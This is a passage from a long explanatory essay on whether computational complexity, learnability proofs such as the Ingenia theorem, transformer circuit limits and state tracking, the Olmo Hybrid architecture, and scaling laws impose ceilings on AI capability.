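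The theorem also leaves out much of what a computer can do. An ordinary program can use the individual digits of a number to select its next step, so it might in theory be faster than any method that only adds and multiplies. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that the proof provides no technique for handling this extra ability and that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson is less sure that it is out of reach, and says that a proof of P ≠ NP could come tomorrow or in a year.

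Two other results from November show how a proved limit can apply to one method but not to the problem itself. Linear programming is the task of choosing the best values for many quantities under linear constraints, such as how much of each product a factory should make from a fixed supply of materials. Fast algorithms have existed since 1979, but the number of steps they take depends on how many digits the numbers have. OpenAI's models found an algorithm whose step count does not, and they also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls these the two big open problems in optimisation.

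The allowed solutions of a linear program form a many-sided solid, and the simplex method walks along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. According to the conjecture, a fairly short walk connects any two corners. Because this is false, any edge-walking method must take extremely long from some starting points, however well it chooses its route. This would put a ceiling on a mind that could solve these problems only by walking along edges, but not on one that knew other methods. The simplex method still usually works well in practice.

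### Why hardness leaves room for differences

Finding proofs is hard in general, for mathematicians as much as for computers. Even deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete. Myhrvold had expected difficult mathematics to keep people in work, because some of its problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers. But mathematicians had worked on VP ≠ VNP since the late 1970s before machines proved it.

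Gwern quotes Aaronson's related point that, to outdo people, machines would need only better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones people got from evolution, not fast methods for every NP problem. This suggests that Adams has the implication backwards. If a practical algorithm solved every NP problem quickly, anyone with a computer could run it, and a brilliant mind would have little advantage over a dull one on problems with easily checked answers. Because there is probably no such algorithm, success depends on knowing which shortcuts work on the problems that actually arise, and minds can differ enormously in that knowledge.

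Hardness therefore limits every mind equally on the worst cases, but minds with the same computational resources can still perform very differently on other cases. Whether a machine can learn good enough shortcuts in feasible time is a separate problem with its own hardness results.

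## Has human-level AI been proved too hard to learn from data?

A machine could pick up many of people's shortcuts by learning from examples of what people do, as language models do when they train on human text. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents what it calls a formal proof that this cannot feasibly produce anything like a human mind. The paper accepts that thinking is a kind of computation, so some program behaves as people do, but claims that finding such a program from data would take an astronomical amount of time. This would be a ceiling on minds built by learning from data, but a brain could be above it, and so could a machine that got the same program some other way.

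### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

A string of n bits describes each situation. The task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, at most K bits long, that satisfies

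Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of things people might do in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. A random guess is right with probability |B_s|/|B|, and the program only has to beat that by ε(n), which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Ingenia only has to produce such a program with probability δ(n), which can be just as small. If both are 1/n² and situations are 100 bits long (n = 100), it is enough that one attempt in 10,000 yields a program that beats guessing by 0.01 percentage points.

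### From a known hard problem to Ingenia's

To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues start from an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone is given examples that each pair a string of n bits with a single bit. They are promised that either some short, fast program always predicts the single bit correctly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin flip. They must decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, despite the large difference between them.

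Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance by giving the method the examples, with the strings as "situations" and the single bits as "behaviours". They would run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best. If a perfect program exists, the method should eventually find one that beats chance. With a success rate of one in 10,000, the probability that 100,000 runs all fail is below one in 20,000. If no short program beats chance, the method can't find one. The best program's score therefore shows which case holds, and the total computation grows only as a power of n. So a fast method for Ingenia's task would give a fast method for an NP-hard problem, which is probably impossible.

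Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem and conclude from it that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable, because that would require a feasible procedure for finding it. They say the systems that engineers build in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human in casual tests but are wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that learning one capacity at a time, such as language or perception, would not help, because a feasible way to learn the parts and combine them would be a feasible way to learn the whole.

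They also want psychologists to give up "makeism", their name for the belief that people can build a mind and that building one is enough to explain it. Psychologists should instead use the theory of computation to check their own theories. A theory that implies people routinely solve an intractable problem, for example, needs revising. They add that behaviour alone can't show how a mind works, just as a sorted list doesn't show which of many sorting methods produced it. This advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the theorem.

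### Whose behaviour is in the data?

The proof's weak point is how it connects the formal problem to people. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a rebuttal that the same journal later published, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) of the University of Toronto points out that the source of the data changes between the description of the task and the proof. In the description, the data come from people, but in the proof they can come from any source that a fast program could imitate, and Ingenia's method has to work on all such sources.

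The proof needs this freedom because it gives the method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may look nothing like human behaviour. A method could learn very well from people and still fail on those examples. So the theorem shows only that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

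Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its type are hard in general. The dinner problem is NP-hard when friends have up to three wishes each, but if no friend has more than two, a fast algorithm can find a suitable guest list whenever one exists.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out learning tasks that machines can learn. The proof uses no fact about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" throughout with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The same steps would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify these photographs, yet a convolutional network did so in 2012. His second example is learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The proof would imply that this is intractable too, although it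 is easy at any size. This example avoids an objection that van Rooij and colleagues could raise to the first, that ImageNet has a fixed size while their theorem is about what happens as situations get more complex.

Another problem is that success only requires beating chance. Suppose every question has the same four possible replies and exactly one is acceptable each time, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If "yes" is the acceptable reply to 40% of questions, a program that always answers "yes" beats chance by 15 points without learning anything about the questions. Some constant answer will beat chance whenever people use some behaviours more often than others, which they do. Hirahara's hard cases avoid this because 0 and 1 are almost equally common in them. For real human data, the task as stated is probably trivial. Imitating people closely is much harder, and may be very hard, but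 the theorem doesn't show that it is.

### Can anyone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy thinks that repairing the proof would have to begin with a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, since nobody can prove anything about a source of data without describing it. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, which makes it hard to argue that it is so varied as to be almost arbitrary. For example, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules.

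A more promising idea is to look for some part of human behaviour that no machine could learn. People with enough paper can carry out very complicated procedures, including cryptographic ones whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know the procedure. But if the data include people's written working, the procedure may be easy to learn, and if they include a computer program for it, the learner could use that. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the learner will fail, but another person would too, so this can't be a ceiling on machines alone.

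A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, because a learner with a suitable bias can easily solve problems that are hopeless for a blind search. Researchers may never find a suitable bias for learning human behaviour. Guerzhoy argues that nobody has proved that they won't, though he doesn't claim to have proved the opposite.

Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct answer to Guerzhoy. The closest is a remark by van Rooij on X, which Guerzhoy cites, stressing that the proof allows only data that a fast process could generate. Guerzhoy replies that this still includes a great deal of data that no human would ever produce. In 2026, van Rooij and Guest were still arguing along the same lines. Radboud University, where both work, reports that they compared AI models to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone could explain the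 tides. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a predictive model as an explanation of the mind, but it is no reason to think that machines can't learn to predict.

Children are also evidence against the theorem's intended conclusion. They learn to behave like people largely from examples of how people behave. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues accept, then a child's learning is an efficient method for a task very like Ingenia's, and Ingenia may use any method. If children manage only because the situations they meet are limited in size, a machine could benefit from the same limit. A better objection is that children inherit most of what they need, and engineers don't know how to supply it. The hard part would then be finding the right starting point, which evolution had billions of years to do.

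### Is designing a mind too hard?

A more general argument is that designing general intelligence is intractable, with or without human data. Suppose that designers score programs on a measure like Legg and Hutter's, adjusted for running time, and look for the best program of a given length. The conjecture is that the computation needed for this search grows exponentially with the length. The program would run quickly once found, as brains do, but nobody could find it from scratch.

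Most of the support for this conjecture comes from analogies. A general problem solver seems too good to be easy to find, a bit like a fast algorithm for every NP problem. The obvious methods for ideal prediction also require exponential amounts of computation. But designers don't need the best program, and a good one may be far easier to find.

The strongest objection to this view is that evolution produced human minds with limited resources. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, presents this as a dilemma for anyone who thinks that minds are physical and that producing them is intractable if P ≠ NP. They must accept either that P = NP or that human-level minds arose on Earth by an exponentially unlikely accident. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such an accident. One can also avoid the dilemma by denying that producing minds is intractable,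 which seems the most natural response.

Defenders of intractability can accept that evolution produced human intelligence by accident. In a large enough universe, even extremely unlikely things happen somewhere, and only the places where evolution succeeded contain observers. We would find ourselves in such a place however unlikely success was, so the fact that evolution produced us is little evidence of how hard that was.

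This reply is logically sound, but it works only if the universe is enormous. Roughly 10⁴⁰ cells may have lived on Earth. If each had been a blind guess at a design, together they could have found about 133 bits of it, or 17 characters of text. Repeating this on 10²⁴ planets, perhaps as many as the observable universe contains, would add only 80 bits. Specifying a brain presumably takes many more. So either evolution produced brains mostly by building on partial successes, in which case engineers might be able to do the same, or the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see and we exist through extraordinary luck.

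Other animals offer a better test, because human observers would exist whether or not octopuses were intelligent. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Evolution seems to have produced considerable intelligence in both lines, so reaching that level can't be extraordinarily unlikely. If there was an extremely lucky step, it probably came later, perhaps between our ape ancestors and us.

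But that makes the timing surprising. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 7 million years ago, and trees may survive on Earth for another 600 million years. On the rare planets where such a lucky step happens, it should be about equally likely to happen at any point in the time available, so the chance of it coming in the first 7 million years is only about 1%. The step might instead have depended on some older feature, such as grasping hands. If that feature was 100 million years old, the chance of the step coming this early rises to one in seven, and the timing isn't surprising.

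The history of AI also fits poorly with a hard step between apes and people. Programs beat the best humans at chess, which no ape can play, long before they could reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. In 2026, programs proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Even if the lucky step was real, engineers would not have to repeat it. Every human embryo grows a working brain from the same kind of instructions, so engineers could in principle copy the hard part from the brain and improve the rest. The intractability of design would then limit only those who start from nothing. Training on human text may be a crude way of copying and improving on the brain, since it starts from what human minds produced.

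### What a sound proof would have to show

In his survey, Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of arguments against language models are about what they can learn. He includes LeCun's argument about world models. A large enough network could probably represent how the world works, so the dispute is about whether it can learn this from text.

A proof of such a limit would have to describe the relevant data precisely enough to show that typical examples are hard to learn from at the sizes that matter in practice. It would have to cover any bias that engineers could realistically build in or discover. To show that the limit applies to machines but not brains, it would also have to identify something that evolution or childhood supplies and that engineers can neither copy nor replace.

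Computer scientists have proved a limit of roughly this form for an artificial problem. In this problem, there are 100 switches and a lamp that is on exactly when an odd number of switches in a secret set of 50 are on. The learner sees random settings of the switches and whether each setting turns the lamp on. A learner that knows only 49 of the 50 switches still can't predict the lamp better than chance, so it has no partial success to build on. Methods that learn only from averages over many examples, as the usual training of neural networks largely does, would need an astronomical number of steps. But a program that treats each example as an equation can work out the secret set from little more than 100 examples. Nobody has yet identified any part of human behaviour that brains can learn but that a similar proof shows machines cannot.

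## What can one neural architecture compute that another cannot?

The lamp problem is hard to learn, but a small network can represent its solution, because the network only has to count how many of the 50 secret switches are on. For some other problems, no setting of a network's weights gives a solution, so no training method can find one. These limits depend on the network's design, and theorists have worked out several of them.

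### A fixed number of steps

A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time, so a transformer with 32 layers does 32 rounds of work before it outputs the next token, however long its input is. A longer input only adds work to each round.

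Theorists compare this with Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that have to happen one after another.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input length n grows. The number of gates may grow at most as a power of n. The gates compute NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and all except NOT can have any number of inputs.

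NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs, the depth grows in proportion to log n, and the number of gates grows as a power of n. It contains all of TC⁰.

A constant-depth circuit that can test whether at least k of its n input bits are 1 can also decide whether the number of 1s is even. It runs the test for every k at once, then combines the results in a few more steps.

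*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why transformers of fixed depth stay inside TC⁰. A small constant-depth circuit can compute one layer, though it needs majority gates because attention averages over many positions. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another constant-depth circuit. The argument makes the realistic assumption that each number inside the network uses a number of bits proportional to log n.

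### Five cups

State tracking means working out the current state of something from its starting state and a series of changes. In a shell game, for example, a performer swaps cups two at a time and the audience has to say where the ball ended up. Following a chess game from a list of moves also requires state tracking.

With two cups, the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is even, so the problem is in TC⁰. With more cups, the order of the swaps matters too. Constant depth is still enough for three or four cups, but probably not for five. David Barrington proved in 1986 that any problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a question about rearranging five objects. A constant-depth circuit for five cups would therefore give one for every problem in NC¹, making TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class.

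A circuit of logarithmic depth can follow the cups by combining the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then combining the results in pairs until one rearrangement remains. For 1,024 swaps, this takes ten rounds.

The claim that a fixed-depth transformer can't keep track of five shuffled cups depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody had even ruled out by August 2026 that TC⁰ contains all of P. Many theorists also trusted the Exponential Time Hypothesis until AI models refuted it that October. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists other hardness results that had depended on it.

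Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a limit on what transformers can compute, and their proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture. The limit has no practical effect, however. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculates that it applies to a 28-layer model only when the number of tokens in the prompt has more than 10³⁴ digits.

The conjecture also leaves open what a transformer can do with inputs of limited length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers can combine changes in pairs too, and that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n changes (the brackets mean rounding up). By this formula, 32 layers can follow 64 swaps and 80 layers can follow about 260,000. The paper gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.

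Merrill and Sabharwal then tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers to keep track of five objects through as many as 1,024 rearrangements. For networks with 6 to 24 layers, the number of rearrangements they could follow with 95% accuracy doubled with roughly every five extra layers, close to the four in the proof. Making a six-layer network wider, with a longer list of numbers for each token, helped much less, adding only about seven rearrangements for each doubling of the width. If these trends hold, following 300 rearrangements takes either 24 layers or six layers with a width of about 200 trillion, far beyond the largest width they trained, which was 1,024.

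### What a fixed memory loses

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size from each step to the next. It can easily track the cups, no matter how long the game lasts. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so the network needs only seven bits of memory, which it updates after every swap.

A network with limited memory cannot always recall its input exactly. Suppose it reads a list of m random bits and only then learns which position it must report. If its memory holds fewer than m bits, there are more possible lists than memory states, so at least two different lists leave the memory in the same state. The network then gives the same answers for both lists and is wrong about one of them at every position where they differ. This proof does not depend on any unproven conjecture. It also applies to brains, though a brain's storage is so large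 that other limits matter sooner.

A transformer avoids the problem by keeping a record of every token, which takes far more memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that one ordinary attention layer stores 512 megabytes for an input of 32,000 tokens, while one of their recurrent layers stores about 1 megabyte. A common memory-saving form of attention reduces the 512 megabytes to 128.

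Trained language models show the same weakness. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which Mamba, a recurrent model, did worse than transformers at copying text and looking up numbers in a phone book. On RULER, which tests how well models find and use information in long texts, Falcon Mamba, a recurrent model with seven billion parameters, scored 68% at 4,000 tokens and zero at 64,000. Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size, scored 95% and 68% at those lengths. The two models were trained differently, so their design may not explain the whole gap.

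*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) studied hybrid models, which have both attention and recurrent layers. After a model read a text, the researchers reset either its attention record or its recurrent memory, kept the other, and then asked a question. The model could not retrieve particular items from the recurrent memory.

### More steps, and what they cost

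A transformer can get around its limit by using chain of thought, in which it writes intermediate text and reads it back before answering. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers, so a model that writes down the arrangement after each swap has only one easy update to make per pass.

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how much writing intermediate tokens adds to what a transformer can compute. A transformer that writes a number of tokens proportional to log n, where n is the input length, can still only solve problems in TC⁰. To see why, suppose n is 1,024 and the model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1. There are only 1,024 possible chains, so a constant-depth circuit could check all of them at once and pick out the one the model would actually write.

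Transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of tokens they write before answering can grow as a power of the length of the input. With no limit on the number of tokens, they can simulate any Turing machine by writing down what the machine does at each step. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the transformer adds up the head's past moves to get its position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote.

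The model has to write the tokens one after another, which takes time, and the work of attention grows with the square of the text's length. Errors also accumulate unless the model corrects them. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row.

Many short chains run in parallel can't always replace one long chain. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study a problem in which a model gets a list of links between points and has to say which of two points is connected to a third. Under another standard conjecture, they prove that a majority vote over many chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing, even if the number of chains grows as a power of the number of points. A single long chain can solve the problem by following the links. In tests on trained models, they also found that longer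 chains had a large advantage. This is a weakness of Bostrom's collective superintelligence, because on such problems a million copies that each think briefly, without communicating, may achieve less than one copy that thinks for longer.

Adding layers also gives a network more steps. To solve the connection problem, a network can first find all paths of up to two links, then four, then eight. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion points and call this limit "practically unbounded". But for n points their construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about 10²⁸ tokens for 2.1 billion points. A deeper network usually has more parameters too, and its developers have to fix the depth before they know how long the inputs will be.

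A looped transformer repeats the same layers as many times as the input requires, so it can get deeper without extra parameters. It can follow the cups through n swaps with a number of loops proportional to log n. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) compare looping with writing tokens on calculations made of many small operations. The number of loops depends on the longest chain of operations in which each needs the previous result, while the number of tokens depends on the total number of operations. For 1,024 swaps combined in pairs, that is about 10 loops or 1,000 tokens. But each loop processes the whole input again, and in their proofs the network also has to get wider as the problem grows. They argue that a loop and a written token still take a similar amount of time, because chips can do most of a loop's work in parallel.

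Xu and Sato also prove that chain of thought has an advantage over looped networks in estimating quantities too hard to count exactly. The advantage arises because a model using chain of thought can choose its tokens partly by chance, while the looped networks in their comparison are deterministic. A looped network with access to random numbers would presumably do as well.

*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) compares three designs on questions that break down into smaller ones, such as "What is (6 + 2) × (4 − 5)?". Under standard assumptions, each design can answer all such questions only if some resource grows with n, the number of parts. The table covers questions whose parts form about log n levels.

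| Design | What has to grow | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that answers at once | number of layers, with log n | about log n |
| Recurrent network | memory, with log n or n, depending on the order of the input | about n |
| Transformer with chain of thought | number of written tokens, with n | about n |

So even on a single type of problem, the best design depends on whether time, memory or network size is in shortest supply.

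### Olmo Hybrid

Because attention is good at recall and recurrence is good at state tracking, engineers have combined them. In April 2026, Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, published Olmo Hybrid, a language model with seven billion parameters. One layer in four uses attention, and the other three use a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet. Its memory is a table of numbers S, which changes with each token t:

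S_t = S_(t−1) · α_t (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ.

The network computes the lists of numbers k_t and v_t from the current token, along with α_t and β_t, which lie between 0 and 1. I is the identity matrix, and multiplying the memory by it leaves the memory unchanged. Each step only multiplies the old memory by a matrix and adds something to it, so a computer can combine many steps in parallel during training, which older recurrent networks did not allow.

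The factor 2 in the formula matters for the cups. If k is (1, −1)/√2 and β is close to 1, the expression in brackets is almost the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps two stored items. Without the 2, both rows would be close to (½, ½), so the matrix would replace each item with roughly the average of the two, and the network could no longer tell them apart.

Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network can solve a problem that neither can solve alone. In this problem, a program stores a long list of bits and sets five variables to positions in the list. It then swaps the variables many times and looks up the bit at the position that the first variable now holds. A transformer of fixed depth can't track the swaps, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and a recurrent network can't store the list. In a hybrid, recurrent layers can track the swaps and an attention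 layer can then look up the bit. The reverse order also works, with attention looking up all five bits before the recurrent layers track the swaps. If the input includes enough blank tokens as working space, hybrids can solve every problem in NC¹.

The team then trained small networks on short programs of this kind. When the programs only swapped variables, the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of swaps increased, while the recurrent network and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect. On pure recall, the transformer and the hybrid were nearly perfect, while the recurrent network got 83% with 64 stored bits and 68% with 128, where guessing would give 50%. Only the hybrid stayed nearly perfect on the combined problem. A hybrid without the factor 2 fell to 57% on the hardest version.

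The recurrent network failed at recall sooner than the proof requires. Its memory was almost certainly big enough for 128 bits, which fit into eight 16-bit numbers. It presumably failed because it did not learn to store them reliably during training.

In the full-size comparison, Olmo Hybrid was nearly the same size as the transformer Olmo 3 and was trained in nearly the same way, on up to six trillion tokens of text. It reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 49% fewer tokens, and the same prediction error on web text with 35% fewer. On RULER, a test of how well models handle long texts, it scored 85% at 64,000 tokens, compared with the transformer's 71%. Part of that lead came from a different method of preparing the model for long texts, since the hybrid scored 77% with Olmo 3's method.

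After the main stage of pretraining, the hybrid was worse at writing code (17% against 20%), and after the next stage it was less than one point better. This is surprising because the theorem's example is a computer program. After a first attempt at the later stages of training, the hybrid was stronger on knowledge than its Olmo 3 counterpart but weaker at long mathematical reasoning. Merrill and colleagues expect better-adapted training data would help.

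They also fitted the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to each design, using seven model sizes from 60 million to one billion parameters and five amounts of text per size. When all five constants could vary, the exponents α and β were statistically indistinguishable between designs, and the other constants were too uncertain to compare. So Merrill and colleagues set both exponents to 0.22 for every design and refitted the rest. The data coefficient B was then 83.7 for the hybrid (95% confidence interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). A and E showed no clear difference.

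With an exponent of 0.22, this difference in B means the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much text as the hybrid to shrink the data term to the same size. The first fit, with all constants free, projects that this ratio grows from 1.3 at one billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion. The hybrid's advantage is less certain for a fixed amount of computation. At 10²² operations, the projected loss is 2.27 for the hybrid and 2.31 for the transformer, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

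A lower B helps a design reach a given loss with less data, but it doesn't lower the irreducible loss E, and the fits give no good evidence that E differs between designs. The second fit also can't show whether one design improves at a faster rate, because it assumes the designs have equal exponents.

### Why would following cups help with exams?

Few MMLU questions resemble a shell game, so it isn't obvious why a network that can follow a shell game should need less training text to do well on them. Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation based on a 2023 model of scaling laws by Michaud and colleagues. In this model, predicting text consists of a huge number of small tasks, which a network learns one at a time, starting with the most common. It learns each task either completely or not at all, but there are so many tasks that the total loss falls smoothly.

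Merrill and colleagues also assume that every design has some fraction ε of these tasks that it cannot express exactly. The network can still memorise the common cases of such a task, but this takes more examples or more parameters. A more expressive design needs fewer parameters for memorising, which leaves more for everything else, so it can get better even at tasks that the weaker design could also express.

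The model predicts that more expressive power lowers A or B but does not change the exponents, which matches the measurements. More expressive power lowers E, the loss that remains with unlimited resources, only if memorising never works as well as a real solution. For example, if ε is 1% and memorising gives half the benefit, the weaker design's E is higher by 0.5% of the reduction in loss from learning every task properly. That would be a small but real difference in ceilings. Merrill and colleagues think their data fit best with no such difference, and with the weaker design needing more text, but not more parameters, to learn some tasks.

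Their own experiments cast doubt on this explanation. If the hybrid learned faster because it could follow swaps, removing the factor 2 should have made it perform worse. Instead, at one billion parameters, the average prediction error on a set of benchmarks was 0.669 bits per byte of text with the factor and 0.667 without it. Hybrids with Mamba layers, which can't compute anything outside TC⁰, did do worse, at 0.698, but Mamba differs from Gated DeltaNet in other ways too. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that the gain may come from something else, such as more stable training, or that Gated DeltaNet without the factor may have some other advantage in what it can express. The finding that the hybrid needs less training text is well supported, but the cause is still unknown.

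### One pass or many

The theorem that hybrids can compute more than transformers applies to models that answer without writing intermediate text. A transformer that can write enough intermediate text can solve every problem in P, which includes all of NC¹, though a hybrid may need fewer tokens. Hybrids are also limited in a single pass, and *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proposes adding retrieval steps to reduce those limits.

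Kurtulush measured how much chain of thought helps three ordinary language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On two sets of mathematics problems, the models scored between 5% and 40% when they had room for little more than the answer, and between 63% and 94% with chain of thought. On MMLU and a set of school science questions, chain of thought added at most five points. The models may have memorized some of those answers from their training data.

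The theorems on the limits of fixed depth don't require such low mathematics scores. Problems in the easier set take two to eight steps, and the models have 28 to 64 layers, so some setting of the weights could probably do much better in a single pass. Training hadn't produced such weights, as also happened with Bai and colleagues' multiplication network.

A language model that can run code needs only a few lines to track a billion swaps, because an ordinary computer can do as many steps in sequence as the problem requires. TC⁰ is therefore a ceiling on one pass through a network of fixed depth, and a system that can write, loop or call tools is limited by time, memory and money instead. But the model still has to choose what to write and which program to run, and it makes each choice through passes of fixed depth. Extra passes help only if it has learned in training to divide a problem into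 steps that each fit in one pass.

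## Do different architectures level off at different heights as they grow?

Theorems about depth and memory concern which problems a design can solve. They leave open how fast it improves as its developers spend more on it. Scaling laws measure that. If researchers choose the best mix of model size and training text for every budget, the law with separate terms for parameters and data reduces to

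L(C) = E + A/C^γ,

where C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. Two designs can then differ in the floor E (the irreducible loss), in the exponent γ or in the coefficient A.

### Floor, exponent and coefficient

Two designs have different ceilings in the strict sense only if their loss floors differ. If one design has a floor of 1.9 and another a floor of 1.8, no amount of compute will bring the first down to a loss of 1.85. If the floors are equal, either design can eventually reach any loss the other can, and they differ only in how much compute they need. Researchers express that difference as a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the weaker design needs to reach the same loss.

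A better coefficient gives the same compute multiplier at every scale. For example, if both designs have an exponent of 0.1 and one has a coefficient 6.7% lower, the other needs twice as much compute to match it, because 0.933¹⁰ is about one half.

If one design has a better exponent, the multiplier grows with the budget. Suppose two designs have the same floor and the same loss at some starting budget, but their exponents are 0.1 and 0.125. With 100,000 times the starting budget, the first design cuts the part of its loss above the floor to about a third. The second makes the same cut with 10,000 times the starting budget, so the multiplier is 10. When the first has used 10 billion times the starting budget, the multiplier is 100. A developer who can't afford 100 times the budget may care about the exponent as much as about a true ceiling.

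### LSTMs and other early rivals

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a transformer's loss followed a power law in its size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The network's shape hardly mattered. The loss of a network with 6 very wide layers was within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Their formulas let the loss fall toward zero, although they wrote that it must level off before getting there.

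They also trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the recurrent design that most language researchers used before transformers. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that the transformers had a better exponent for model size because they made use of long contexts. That fits the theory, since an LSTM has to fit everything it has read into a fixed-size memory.

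In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The ranking changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size and a higher one at the largest. The ordinary transformer was not always the best at a given size, but it improved the fastest overall. Between the same two sizes, its loss fell by 8.4%, while the loss of Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute, fell by 2.7%.

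One convolutional design almost stopped improving when it grew from 741 million to 2.3 billion parameters. Its loss fell only from 1.76 to 1.75, and its scores on language tests got worse. The experiment can't show whether this was a ceiling, because every model trained for the same number of steps, which may have been too few for the largest. Poor choices about how to enlarge a network can have the same effect. The Switch Transformer, which sends each token to one of many specialised parts, got worse between 3.9 and 29.6 billion parameters, and Tay and colleagues attribute this to how they scaled it up.

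### From 7.9 times to 29 times

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared LSTMs and transformers more carefully, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. A transformer without four post-2017 refinements had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the difference comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

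The largest model had only 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and the models processed only 128 tokens at a time. With the floor set at 1.9, the two targets correspond to losses of 5.3 and 4.4. At a loss of L, a model's predictions are about as uncertain as an even choice among e^L tokens, which is about 200 tokens for the first target and 80 for the second.

The figure of 29 also seems to depend on extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 10¹⁷ operations. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM needs roughly eight times as many operations to get within 2.5 of the floor.

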